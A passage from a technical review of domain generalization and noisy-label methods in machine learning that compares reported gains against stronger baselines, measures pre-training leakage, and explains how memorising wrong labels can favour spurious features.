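Cha and colleagues also tested the penalty on the tissue images of Camelyon17, from the WILDS collection. These look nothing like ImageNet photographs, so the assumption looks least plausible here. They left out each of the five hospitals in turn, and the penalty raised average accuracy with the ImageNet network from 94.9% to 95.6%, a small gain.

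### The methods under one protocol

Cha and colleagues compare MIRO with earlier penalties under DomainBed's rules, using an ImageNet ResNet-50 and training-domain validation:

| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.2% | 77.3% | 67.6% | 47.8% | 44.0% | 64.2% |
| IRM | 83.5% | 78.5% | 64.3% | 47.6% | 33.9% | 61.6% |
| V-REx | 84.9% | 78.3% | 66.4% | 46.4% | 33.6% | 61.9% |
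| DANN | 83.6% | 78.6% | 65.9% | 46.7% | 38.3% | 62.6% |
| CORAL | 86.2% | 78.8% | 68.7% | 47.6% | 41.5% | 64.5% |
| MIRO | 85.4% | 79.0% | 70.5% | 50.4% | 44.3% | 65.9% |

MIRO outperforms ERM on all five datasets, by 0.3 to 2.9 points. V-REx has a lower average than ERM almost entirely because of DomainNet. On the other four datasets, V-REx averages 69.0% and ERM 69.2%.

The table combines results from different experiments. Cha and colleagues took the IRM, V-REx, DANN and CORAL figures from DomainBed and the ERM figures from their own earlier study, in which ERM scored higher on DomainNet. In the first version of DomainBed, ERM reached 41.2% on DomainNet and CORAL 41.8%, so the 2.5 points by which CORAL falls behind ERM in this table probably reflect a difference in training. This problem affects MIRO's lead over ERM less, because the same research group produced both results.

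### Invariant features alone

In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) start from the view that invariant features discard too much. They study segmentation of three-dimensional medical scans, where a network assigns a class to every point. A frozen pre-trained network supplies features that hardly change between scanners. Training on these features alone worked no better than training on the raw scans with strong data augmentation. A network given both relied on the raw scan and largely ignored the stable features. Diaz and colleagues therefore blank out random input channels during training, so that the network must sometimes work without the raw scan. They report strong gains when the imaging method, disease or hospital changes.

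They argue that the raw scan is worth keeping because it contains information about the label that the stable features lack, so in any given domain the best predictor that uses both is better than the best one that uses the stable features alone. However, the best predictor may differ between domains, and a network cannot learn the right one for a new domain by training on others. In the reversed domain of ColoredMNIST, a predictor that used the correct colour rule could reach 90% accuracy, compared with 75% from shape. A network that learned its colour rule in the other two domains gets 10%. Blanking out the colour at random would force the network to learn shapes, but it would not stop the network from relying on colour whenever both are visible. The method should therefore work where unstable features keep most of their relation to the label in a new domain, which is more plausible for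 a change of scanner than for a reversed colour rule.

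## How much of the reported gain survives a stricter comparison?

A method's reported gain is the difference between its accuracy and a baseline's, so a weak baseline makes the method look better. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz showed this for domain shift, where careful tuning of ERM removed almost all of the lead reported for other methods. Later researchers made the comparison stricter by training the baseline on the clean labels that noisy-label methods use only for tuning, giving it better standard training, or checking how much of the accuracy came from pre-training.

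### Training on the clean validation labels

Many methods for training on wrong labels still need some correct ones to set hyperparameters and decide when to stop training. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) asked what happens if one trains directly on those correct labels. They studied *weakly supervised* text classification, where simple rules supply the training labels. A rule might label every message to a bank that contains the word "stolen" as a report of a lost card. Rules take little work, but their mistakes are systematic because every message with the same keyword gets the same label.

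On most of the eight English datasets in *Weaker Than You Think*, a language model trained only on the clean samples outperformed the noisy-label methods once it had about ten samples per class. Anyone with enough clean labels to tune such a method could therefore often have done better by training on those labels directly.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that the datasets were too easy. They compared a model trained only on clean labels with one trained on the rules' labels and one trained on the rules' labels and then on the clean ones. For each dataset they looked for the *crossover point*, the number of clean labels at which the clean-only model catches up with the better of the other two. They confirmed the original result on the older datasets, then repeated the experiment on harder tasks, including customers' questions to a bank (Banking77),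 product reviews (Amazon31) and unfair clauses in terms of service (Claude9). The last column below is the number of labels divided by the number of classes.

| Dataset | Classes | Crossover point | Clean labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of six older datasets | mostly few | under 200 | varies |
| Banking77 | 77 | over 1,000 | over 13 |
| Amazon31 | 31 | over 1,000 | over 32 |
| Claude9 | 9 | not reached with 200 | 22 on average |

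The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest if we count labels per class. For Banking77, a thousand labels is only about 13 per class. Amazon31 is a clearer exception. In Claude9, more than 90% of the examples belong to one class, so if the 200 clean labels have the same proportions, the other eight classes share fewer than 20. Rules are most useful in such a case, because a random sample contains hardly any examples of the rare classes.

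The reply also leaves part of the original criticism unanswered. Its models were trained in the ordinary way on labels chosen by a majority vote of the rules, and Zhang and colleagues found that two more elaborate methods, COSINE and ARS2, did not consistently improve on this. Their evidence therefore supports collecting noisy labels from rules, but not using special methods to train on them. The comparison also slightly favours the rules, because their writers first looked at clean examples (250 for Amazon31) that the clean-only model did not train on. Adding these to its training data would lower the crossover for Amazon31 by roughly 250 labels, but it would still be far above the crossovers for the older datasets.

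It is unclear how far this applies to images. A pre-trained language model can learn a text task from a few dozen examples, whereas most of the CIFAR-10 networks in the label-noise experiments started from random weights and would learn little from ten images per class. But some image experiments use far more clean labels. Reporting the best epoch's test score on CIFAR-10 uses the correct labels of all 10,000 test images, or 1,000 per class. Nested dropout needs a validation set to decide how many features to keep, and if that set has clean labels, a fair comparison should let the baseline train on them too.

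### Cross-entropy with standard techniques

Image classifiers can also be compared with a stronger baseline that needs no clean labels. *Unleashing the Potential of Regularization Strategies in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes one called RegCE, which combines plain cross-entropy training with three widely used techniques.

One technique is a sharp drop in the learning rate, the size of each training step. RegCE keeps the rate high (0.1) until the training loss stops improving, cuts it to a hundredth, and cuts it again a few epochs later. On CIFAR-100 with 80% symmetric noise, a constant high rate let the network fit the correctly labelled pictures while its loss on the mislabelled ones stayed high. With a constant rate of 0.001 it fitted the wrong labels faster. RegCE also trains on both mildly and strongly altered copies of each picture. Finally, it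 tests a running average of the weights instead of the latest weights $w$:

$$\bar w \;\leftarrow\; m\,\bar w + (1-m)\,w$$

With $m$ close to 1, the average changes slowly and retains some of what the network had learned before it began to memorise.

The next table gives accuracies in per cent for RegCE and for the contrastive penalty of Yi and colleagues, the strongest feature regulariser in the comparison.

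| Dataset and noise | Cross-entropy | Contrastive penalty | RegCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 88.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 40% | 82.7 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 60% | 76.3 | 87.3 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 80% | 59.3 | 83.7 | 77.4 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | 83.2 | 89.0 | 92.2 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | 60.6 | 70.1 | 74.8 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 40% | 52.5 | 65.3 | 70.2 |
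| CIFAR-100, symmetric 60% | 43.2 | 54.2 | 62.9 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 80% | 23.0 | 43.7 | 47.1 |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric 40% | 44.5 | 54.5 | 66.8 |
| ANIMAL-10N | 83.2 | 86.7 | 88.3 |
| Clothing1M | 70.9 | 72.7 | 73.8 |

The penalty's lead over cross-entropy disappears in almost every comparison. The two methods tie on CIFAR-10 at 40% and 60% symmetric noise, and RegCE leads by 0.7 to 12.3 points in all other rows except CIFAR-10 at 80% noise, where the penalty leads by 6.3 points. Kang and colleagues call these two results comparable, but the difference is many times larger than the variation between runs. RegCE leads at the same noise rate on CIFAR-100, so the exception does not show that feature penalties are generally better under heavy noise.

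The contrastive penalty may still be useful. Testing RegCE with the penalty added would settle this, but the comparison does not include that experiment. The penalty might add several points, or it might only prevent the same memorisation that the learning rate already prevents.

This comparison also has weaknesses. Kang and colleagues took the rival scores from the paper by Yi and colleagues and used a slightly different version of the same network. They also describe symmetric noise as flipping a label to any class, so the comparison is fair only if Yi and colleagues chose replacement labels the same way.

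An ablation on CIFAR-100 with 80% symmetric noise shows more clearly what the three techniques contribute, because all its figures come from the same set-up. Accuracy was 31.8% with none of them, 41.2% with only the sharp drop in learning rate, 40.0% with only weight averaging, 36.8% with only the mixed alterations, and 47.8% with all three. The separate gains add up to about 23 points but the combined gain is about 16, so their effects partly overlap. The starting point of 31.8% is also almost 9 points above the published cross-entropy score of 23.0%, so more than a third of RegCE's apparent 24-point lead over cross-entropy comes from some other difference between the set-ups.

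Lemire Paquin and colleagues also found that the learning rate has a large effect. When the learning-rate schedule changes along with the loss or the penalty, it is easy to credit the gain to the wrong change.

For human labelling mistakes, Kang and colleagues report results only for a version of RegCE with a second stage. This version keeps a picture's label if it agrees with the network's predictions on two altered copies of the picture, and treats the other pictures as unlabelled. It reached 94.8% on the worst labels of CIFAR-10N and 74.3% on CIFAR-100N. DivideMix scored 92.6% and 71.1%, and structural regularisation reached 88.7% and 60.8% in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues. A feature penalty could in principle supply the first stage's predictions, so these scores do not rule out that it is useful.

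### A stronger version of ERM

DomainBed tuned ERM's learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) also tuned the length of training, the choice of initial weights and how far the network moves from them. Several of these changes, like MIRO, are meant to keep fine-tuning from damaging the pre-trained features.

The next table shows the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 over PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, TerraIncognita and DomainNet as their changes are added to ERM one at a time.

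| Change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM, with updated normalisation statistics | 63.7% |
| Average the weights over the course of training | 66.0% |
| Retrain on the training and validation pictures together | 66.5% |
| Train the new final layer first, with the rest frozen | 67.3% |
| Set the length of training by validation accuracy | 67.6% |
| Start from weights trained with AugMix | 68.9% |

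The total gain is 5.2 points over this version of ERM, or 4.7 over the 64.2% that Cha and colleagues report. None of the changes is a penalty on features. Weight averaging alone brings ERM to 66.0%, about the same as MIRO's 65.9%. It also serves a similar purpose, because the average includes weights from near the start of training, which keeps the network closer to its pre-trained state.

The last change deserves more caution than the others because Teterwak and colleagues chose AugMix after comparing the accuracy of four sets of ResNet-50 weights on the left-out domains, which is a mild form of oracle selection. AugMix trains a network on ImageNet to give consistent predictions for a picture and its altered copies. A network with the A1 weights, whose training was tuned for high ImageNet accuracy, averaged only 62.3% on the left-out domains, although it was more accurate on ImageNet (80.4%)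 than the AugMix network (79.0%). Differences between initial weights can be larger than most differences between methods, and ImageNet accuracy does not reliably predict which weights will do well on new domains.

Comparisons between ERM++ and methods that start from the standard ImageNet weights should use the ERM++ score with those same weights. That score is 67.6% in the table above but 66.6% in the comparison of initial weights. The AugMix score is also lower in that comparison, at 68.4%, which equals the score of a shorter training run. Shorter training may therefore explain part of the one-point difference, but not all of it.

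Adding feature penalties to progressively stronger baselines shows how much of their gain remains:

| Baseline | Alone | With CORAL | With MIRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.2% | 64.5% | 65.9% |
| ERM with SWAD weight averaging | 66.9% | 67.3% | 68.1% |
| ERM++ | 68.9% | not reported | 69.4% |

MIRO's gain falls from 1.7 points to 1.2 and then to 0.5. This would be expected if MIRO and the other techniques all protect pre-trained features. The 0.5 points is an average, and the effect varies widely by dataset. Adding MIRO to ERM++ gains 2.2 points on TerraIncognita and 1.6 on Office-Home, but loses 1.0 on PACS and a little on the other two datasets. CORAL's gain is small with either baseline, but it does not shrink.

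A better baseline has a larger effect for the vision transformer pre-trained with CLIP, where MIRO had raised accuracy from 61.1% to 73.7%. ERM++ reached 76.9% from CLIP weights. For transformers, it mainly updates the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the picture, and leaves most other weights unchanged. Most of MIRO's 12.6-point gain therefore seems to come from repairing damage that ordinary fine-tuning had caused and that simpler measures can prevent. Starting from DINOv2 weights instead raised ERM++ to 78.6%.

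ERM++ does not beat other methods on every dataset. On VLCS it scored 78.0%, slightly below DANN, CORAL and MIRO in their original comparisons. Teterwak and colleagues question whether higher accuracy on VLCS means much, because one of its four domains contains many ambiguous images.

### Checking a small lead: DSP-Reg

Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DSP-Reg*, propose a penalty at the level of weights, and their results show how to apply these checks to a recent claim. Their idea is that a weight is probably tied to particular domains if its influence differs greatly between them. For each weight $\theta_k$ and training domain $d$, they compute a sensitivity, and from it the relative variation across domains:

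$$s_k^{(d)} = \text{average of }\left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_k}\right)^2 \text{ in domain } d, \qquad c_k = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } s_k^{(d)} \text{ over domains}}{\text{mean of } s_k^{(d)} \text{ over domains}}$$

A weight with sensitivities of 2, 2 and 2 in three domains has $c_k = 0$. If they are 0, 1 and 5, the mean is the same but $c_k$ is 1.08. The method then adds the penalty

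$$\lambda \sum_k c_k \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_k}\right)^2$$

so training favours solutions where the loss does not depend strongly on the weights with a high $c_k$. One weakness is that the derivation uses gradients of the network's output, while the method uses gradients of the loss. These are larger in a domain that the network finds difficult, so $c_k$ can be high merely because one domain is harder than the others. V-REx has a similar problem.

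DSP-Reg averages 66.7% on the same five datasets with a ResNet-50 and the standard ImageNet weights. The next-best methods in the comparison, GMDG and GGA, both average 66.3%, and ERM averages 63.3%.

To judge the lead over the rivals, one needs the uncertainty of each average. Han and colleagues repeated their experiments three times and give an uncertainty $e_i$ for each dataset, but none for the average. If the errors on the five datasets are independent, the uncertainty of the average is

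$$\frac15\sqrt{e_1^2+e_2^2+e_3^2+e_4^2+e_5^2}$$

This gives an uncertainty of 0.13 for DSP-Reg and about 0.20 for each rival, so the difference between DSP-Reg and a rival has an uncertainty of about 0.24. Before rounding, DSP-Reg leads GMDG by 0.42 points and GGA by 0.36, or roughly one and a half times that uncertainty, and chance could easily produce such a lead. This calculation treats the reported uncertainties as standard errors, but the paper does not define them. If they are standard deviations of the three runs, the lead is two and a half to three times its uncertainty, which would be better evidence of a real gain.

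DSP-Reg leads GMDG by an average of 0.4 points across the five datasets, but it is 1.9 points better on PACS and 1.3 points worse on Office-Home. With differences that large in both directions, the average is weak evidence of which method would do better on a sixth dataset, and more runs on the same five would not settle the question. DSP-Reg's lead over GGA is smaller but more consistent, as it is ahead on all five.

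DSP-Reg beats ERM by 3.4 points using the ERM score in the paper, but by 2.5 points using the 64.2% from Cha and colleagues. It beats weight averaging alone, which scored 66.0%, by 0.7 points. The paper's comparison omits SWAD, which scored slightly higher than DSP-Reg, at 66.9%, without any penalty. Against ERM++ with the standard weights, DSP-Reg is 0.9 points behind or 0.1 ahead, depending on which of the two ERM++ scores is used.

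The penalty may still have an effect despite these comparisons. In the paper's own experiment on PACS, accuracy was 85.5% without the penalty, 85.8% with every $c_k$ set to 1, and 87.5% with the full method. Most of the gain came from penalising domain-sensitive weights more heavily, which is the new part of the method. It is an open question whether any of this gain would remain if the method were combined with weight averaging, as part of MIRO's gain did.

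### Accuracy that comes from pre-training

In these tests, a network may do well on a new domain because it learned something general from the training domains, or because its pre-training already covered the new domain. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu and colleagues separated these two effects by comparing fine-tuning of the whole network with *linear probing*, which trains only a new final layer on frozen features and so depends more on pre-training and less on the training domains. All the networks below are ResNet-50s. MoCo-v2 is a self-supervised pre-training method.

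| Pre-training and test data | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels, PACS photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| ImageNet labels, PACS sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| ImageNet labels, VLCS average | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| ImageNet labels, Office-Home average | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| MoCo-v2, Office-Home average | 43.4% | 57.3% |

On Office-Home, training only a new final layer on frozen ImageNet features scored 67.9%, which was better than fine-tuning. This was also 1.5 to 3.6 points higher than the published scores of IRM, DANN and V-REx, which fine-tune the same kind of network with a penalty. On sketches, however, the frozen features were inadequate, and training the network on the other domains raised its score by 31 points.

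Yu and colleagues then measured how far each test domain is from ImageNet with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the means and covariances of features from two sets of images. On PACS, the distance is 128 for paintings, 149 for cartoons and 210 for sketches, and linear probing did worse than fine-tuning by 17%, 33% and 40% respectively. On Office-Home, linear probing did worse only on clip art, the domain furthest from ImageNet.

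To limit this leak of test information, they recommend that researchers compare methods using self-supervised weights or training from scratch. With self-supervised weights, fine-tuning outperformed linear probing in all their Office-Home averages. This is limited evidence of reduced leakage, because self-supervised features can be useful yet hard for a linear layer to read. With SimCLR-v2 weights, linear probing reached only 7.5% on Office-Home, while fine-tuning reached 53.8%. We can infer little from such a low linear-probing score about whether the pre-training images resembled the test images.

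Whether the overlap is a fault also depends on the purpose of the test. Pre-training that covers the new domain is useful to someone who wants to deploy a classifier. But in a test of whether a penalty such as CORAL helps a network generalise from several domains to another, accuracy gained in pre-training is irrelevant, and it leaves less room for the penalty to improve the result.

The same study found that on DomainNet and NICO++, oracle selection of hyperparameters for each test domain separately raised average accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 points compared with training-domain validation. When the same hyperparameters were used for three test domains, the gain fell to between 0.04 and 0.72 points. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend testing each trained network on several domains. They add that test labels can influence results even under DomainBed's rules, because researchers may already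 know from earlier experiments which range of settings works well. A gain of this size from oracle selection could account for all of DSP-Reg's lead over competing methods, though nothing in the DSP-Reg paper suggests that Han and colleagues chose their settings this way.

Pre-training on web data makes overlap with test pictures harder to avoid. For *ERM++*, Teterwak and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web pictures, for copies of test pictures. They sampled 200 pictures from each dataset and inspected the closest match to each one. About 9% of the sampled pictures from PACS, 8% from Office-Home and 7.5% from DomainNet had a near-exact copy, while none from VLCS or TerraIncognita did.

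CLIP can also classify pictures without training on the task, by comparing each picture with a short text for every class. The next table compares this *zero-shot* accuracy with that of ERM++ starting from the same CLIP weights. FMoW, from *WILDS*, contains satellite images.

| Dataset | CLIP, zero-shot | ERM++ from CLIP weights |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| VLCS | 82.4% | 83.2% |
| Office-Home | 82.3% | 85.9% |
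| DomainNet | 57.7% | 61.1% |
| TerraIncognita | 23.1% | 59.5% |
| FMoW | 19.7% | 48.2% |

With this network, training on the training domains adds less than a point of accuracy on PACS and VLCS, so these datasets hardly measure what a method learns from those domains. TerraIncognita and FMoW remain useful. The problem with PACS and VLCS is separate from the benchmark misspecification that Salaudeen and colleagues describe, and a dataset can have both.

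### Pictures that pre-training did not learn

Copies in the pre-training data are an imperfect guide, because a network may have seen a picture without learning what it shows. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, therefore measured how well a pre-trained network had already connected each test picture with its label. For a picture $I$ and a text $T$ such as "a photo of a dog", the *alignment score* is the cosine similarity of their vectors before any fine-tuning:

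$$\text{alignment}(I,T) = \frac{\langle f_I(I),\, f_T(T)\rangle}{\lVert f_I(I)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(T)\rVert}$$

where $f_I$ and $f_T$ are the network's encoders for pictures and text. They grouped test pictures by this score and measured the accuracy of a fine-tuned network in each group. Accuracy was almost zero for the least aligned pictures and nearly perfect for the most aligned ones. Similarity to the closest picture in LAION-400M predicted accuracy much less well.

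They then used the score to split the test pictures of five DomainBed datasets into an aligned and a misaligned part. Recent methods did very well on the aligned part, sometimes beating a network trained on the test domain itself. All the methods did poorly on the misaligned part, and newer ones were no better than older ones. CLIPood, a recent method that keeps a CLIP network close to its original outputs during fine-tuning, was slightly less accurate on this part than MIRO with weight averaging. Progress on the full benchmarks may therefore reflect better use of features the network already had, with little improvement in learning new ones from the training domains.

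Part of the failure on misaligned pictures may come from wrong test labels. If a picture of a duck is labelled "landbird", a good pre-trained network gives it a low alignment score, and a good classifier's correct answer counts as an error. Mislabelled and ambiguous pictures are therefore concentrated among the least aligned ones and lower every method's accuracy there. Comparisons between methods on the same pictures are less affected, so the finding that newer methods have not overtaken older ones is more reliable than the near-zero accuracy.

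One also cannot tell from the alignment score whether a picture is well aligned because the network saw many similar pictures or because it generalised from different ones. Finding out requires changing the pre-training data, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues did in a 2025 study by removing pictures in styles similar to the test domains from web data. According to the summary by Teterwak and colleagues, such overlap in style has a substantial effect on accuracy in new domains. So when a web-trained network does well on sketches, some of that accuracy comes from sketches it saw in pre-training, and a penalty such as MIRO's preserves this advantage along with anything more general.

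## Why can wrong labels make domain shift worse?

A network with enough capacity can fit its training pictures either by recognising the birds or by relying on the background and memorising the exceptions. Wrong labels reduce the advantage of recognising the birds, because the network then has many exceptions to memorise either way. The details it uses to memorise them can also change in a new domain, which reduces accuracy further.

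### Two ways to fit the same labels

Qiao and Low compare the two options in a two-class linear classifier whose input has three kinds of feature. *Invariant* features, such as the shape of the bird, separate the true classes perfectly in every domain. *Spurious* features, such as the background, match the true class on a share $\gamma$ of the training pictures. *Nuisance* features, such as the exact pattern of the waves, are random numbers unrelated to the class. They far outnumber the training pictures, so the classifier can use them to fit any label on any picture.

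Suppose that each of the $n$ training labels flips with probability $\eta$. A classifier that uses the invariant and nuisance features has to memorise only the flipped labels, which is $n\eta$ pictures. One that uses the spurious and nuisance features has to memorise the flipped labels of birds on their usual background and the correct labels of birds on the other one:

$$n\big[\gamma\eta + (1-\gamma)(1-\eta)\big]$$

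The second number is larger by $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$. With 1,000 pictures, of which 99% show the usual background, the averages are:

| Wrong labels | Memorised by the invariant classifier | Memorised by the spurious classifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 25% | 250 | 255 | 5 |
| 40% | 400 | 402 | 2 |

The difference comes entirely from the ten birds on the unusual background. At 25% noise, an average of 2.5 of them have wrong labels, and these match the background. The spurious classifier therefore has to memorise the other 7.5 labels, and the invariant classifier has to memorise the 2.5 wrong ones. Both also have to memorise the same 247.5 wrong labels, on average, among the other 990 pictures.

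### Why the spurious solution can win

Both classifiers fit every training label, so the training loss hardly distinguishes them. Which one training reaches depends on a known tendency of gradient descent. When a linear classifier can fit all its training data, logistic regression trained for long enough approaches the smallest weights that separate the classes by a given margin.

Memorising a picture makes the weights larger. In a space with many dimensions, the nuisance features of different pictures are nearly perpendicular, so each memorised picture adds roughly the same amount $C$ to the squared norm of the weights. Let $A$ be the squared norm of the invariant weights in the invariant classifier, and $B$ that of the spurious weights in the spurious one. Qiao and Low's Theorem 4.2 states that, with high probability, the spurious classifier has the smaller total norm if

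$$A - B \;\ge\; n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C$$

In the example, the threshold on the right-hand side is $10C$ without noise, $5C$ at 25% noise and $2C$ at 40%. If the term for the invariant weights is $4C$ larger than the term for the spurious ones, gradient descent would favour the invariant classifier without noise and at 25%, but the spurious one at 40%. A stronger spurious correlation also lowers the threshold, because it leaves fewer birds on the unusual background. Waterbirds has 240 such pictures among 4,795, so its threshold would be $240C$ without added noise and $192C$ with 10%.

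### What the theorem assumes

The most important assumption is that the invariant features are harder to use, so that $A$ is larger than $B$. If $A$ and $B$ were equal, the left-hand side would be zero and the invariant classifier would win at every noise rate below 50%. A bird's shape is plausibly harder to learn than the colour of its background, but invariant features need not be harder to learn in other datasets. Qiao and Low give the example of CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which men are rarely blond. A network trained to recognise blond hair could use gender as a shortcut, but gender may be harder to recognise than hair colour.

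The theorem also compares only two extreme classifiers. Qiao and Low remark that a classifier using both kinds of feature could have a smaller norm than either. The result therefore gives a reason why ERM does not learn a purely invariant classifier, but it does not show that ERM ignores the birds.

The theorem also simplifies by treating $C$ as fixed. Suppose the invariant features give a mislabelled duck a score of $m$ in favour of "waterbird". To reach a score of 1 for the wrong label, the nuisance features must contribute $1+m$, and the addition to the squared norm grows with $(1+m)^2$. The theorem doesn't account for the fact that a classifier can reduce this addition by relying less on the invariant features.

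Qiao and Low tested the idea on artificial data with 1,000 examples, 3,000 nuisance features and $\gamma = 0.99$. Without noise, ERM classified new minority examples almost perfectly. As they added wrong labels, its error rose much more on the minority than on the majority, and the spurious classifier's norm tended to fall below the invariant one's. But the invariant and spurious features had the same number of dimensions and the same spread, so $A$ and $B$ should be about equal, in which case the theorem favours the invariant classifier. The simulation therefore supports the predicted trend better than the exact threshold.

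### Wrong labels in the minority group

Judging by the counting argument, wrong labels probably do most of their harm in the minority group. Wrong labels on birds against their usual background add the same number of pictures to both classifiers' lists, so the difference in length between the lists doesn't change. If only minority labels flip, at a rate $q$, that difference is $n(1-\gamma)(1-2q)$, the same as if all labels flipped at that rate.

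*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) introduces a test of this kind, with up to 60% wrong labels in the minority groups and none elsewhere. In the example, 60% means six wrong labels in a thousand, an overall noise rate of 0.6%, which most dataset auditors would consider excellent. Yet the invariant classifier has to memorise six pictures and the spurious one only four, so the background is the better predictor of the training labels. A larger sample with the same faults would not change this.

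Memorisation can cause a similar failure when every label is correct. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on data where a spurious feature matched the label in 90% of examples and was easier to learn than the invariant one. Without random details in each example, the classifier first relied on the spurious feature, then learned the invariant one because of its mistakes on the other 10%. With random details added, it memorised that 10% instead. Its training loss fell to zero, which left no training signal for learning the invariant feature.

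There is some evidence that deep networks, too, rely on memorisation mainly for minority groups. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that disturbing what a network had memorised greatly reduced its accuracy on minority groups but hardly affected its accuracy on the majority.

### How an IRM penalty resists memorisation

If memorisation makes the shortcut viable, a penalty that hinders memorisation should help. Qiao and Low argue that IRMv1 does this, although its purpose is to make the same final layer optimal in every domain. They examine its gradient for a single training example. Let the label be 1 and the network's score $\phi$, so that it gives the label a probability of $\sigma(\phi)$. The derivative in IRM's penalty is then $\phi(\sigma(\phi)-1)$, and the objective for this example is

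$$-\log\sigma(\phi) + \lambda\,\phi^2\big(1-\sigma(\phi)\big)^2$$

Differentiating both terms with respect to $\phi$ gives a common factor $\sigma(\phi)-1$, which is the gradient of the ordinary loss. IRMv1's gradient is therefore the ERM gradient multiplied by

$$\alpha(\phi) = 1 - 2\lambda\,\phi\,\big(1-\sigma(\phi)\big)\big(1-\phi\,\sigma(\phi)\big)$$

When $\alpha$ is negative, a training step that would have raised the probability of the label lowers it.

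Suppose $\lambda = 100$ and a duck is mislabelled "landbird". The network initially gives "waterbird" a high probability, so the score for the wrong label is negative and $\alpha$ is large and positive. Training quickly moves the prediction towards 50%. Once the probability of the wrong label passes about 50.3%, $\alpha$ turns negative and pushes the prediction back. The prediction therefore stays near 50%, whereas ERM would go on to memorise the wrong label.

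According to the formula, the coefficient is negative above a certain score but becomes positive again at a probability of about 78%, which Qiao and Low's description leaves out. IRMv1 thus creates a barrier to memorisation that a network could still cross. With $\lambda = 100$, the penalty reaches about 7.8 at the top of the barrier, whereas fitting the label completely would reduce the ordinary loss by only 0.69 from its value at a 50% prediction. A smaller $\lambda$ lowers the barrier, and below about 4 the coefficient is never negative.

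The calculation for one example also overstates the resistance in a real domain. IRMv1 squares the average derivative over the whole domain, and examples can contribute to this average with opposite signs. If $G$ is the average, the coefficient for an example with label 1 becomes

$$1 + 2\lambda\,G\,\big(1-\phi\,\sigma(\phi)\big)$$

When the contributions cancel, $G = 0$ and the coefficient is 1 for every example, so the penalty does not slow memorisation. But cancellation also lets the network learn general rules confidently, although the single-example calculation suggests that it could not.

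V-REx instead resists memorisation by penalising the variance of the loss across domains. Its gradient for domain $e$ is proportional to the ERM gradient multiplied by $1 + 2\lambda(R_e - \bar R)$, where $R_e$ is the domain's loss and $\bar R$ the average over domains. With $\lambda = 100$, this factor turns negative once a domain's loss is more than 0.005 below average. If the network memorises wrong labels faster in one domain and its loss falls that far, training pushes the loss back up and undoes some of the memorisation. But if the network memorises at the same pace in every domain, the losses stay equal and the penalty has no effect.

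On ColoredMNIST, the barriers limited memorisation even during long training. After 20,000 steps with 25% wrong labels, networks with strong IRM or V-REx penalties had memorised far fewer wrong labels than networks trained with ERM, although complete memorisation, where both penalties vanish, was still possible.

*Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) shows that fitting every training example can make a classifier fail under domain shift. The paper constructs linear problems with two training domains and many more dimensions than examples. In these problems, any classifier that fits all the training examples with some margin has, with high probability, an error of at least 50% in the worst possible domain, even if the training algorithm knows which domain each example came from. A classifier that fits the data and ignores the spurious feature does exist, but the training data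 do not contain enough information to find it. A two-stage method that does not have to fit every example succeeds on the same data. In the paper's simulations, several popular methods for removing spurious features fitted all their training data when the model was large enough. A penalty that allows this cannot solve such problems, however it treats the domains.

### Accuracy on the wrong line

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the usual positive relation between ID and OOD accuracy can reverse when networks fit wrong labels, so that the models with the best ID accuracy have the worst OOD accuracy.

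Their explanation does not require a spurious feature. A classifier must use nuisance features to fit a wrong label, because the features that identify the true class are evidence for the correct label. A classifier that has memorised many wrong labels therefore gives weight to many nuisance features. This may reduce accuracy only slightly on data like the training data, but a new domain can change all of these features at once.

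Sanyal and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier $\hat w$ and a shift that moves only the nuisance features. Their theorem has three conditions:

- Every nuisance feature that the classifier uses has a weight of at least some minimum size, and none has an extremely large one.
- On average, the shift moves these features against the signs of their weights.
- The classifier's scores before the shift are small enough for the combined movement to change the answer.

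When the conditions hold, the shift probably turns a correct positive prediction into a wrong one. Suppose that it moves each nuisance feature by an average of $a$ against the sign of its weight. The average score then changes to

$$\langle\hat w, x\rangle - a\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{nuisance}}|\hat w_i|$$

With $a = 0.25$ and 20 nuisance weights of 0.1, the score falls by 0.5. With 100 such weights it falls by 2.5, enough to reverse many more predictions. A further result relaxes the last condition and shows that the shift can do harm as long as a sizeable share of examples have small scores.

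The link between this theorem and label noise is only partly proved. Sanyal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the noise, the smallest-norm solution that fits noisy labels has at least one large nuisance weight, but the theorem requires all the nuisance weights in use to have a minimum size. The remaining evidence comes from their simulations, where both the number and the average size of these weights grow with the noise rate, though for a classifier trained with a different penalty on its weights.

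### Four hundred networks on satellite images

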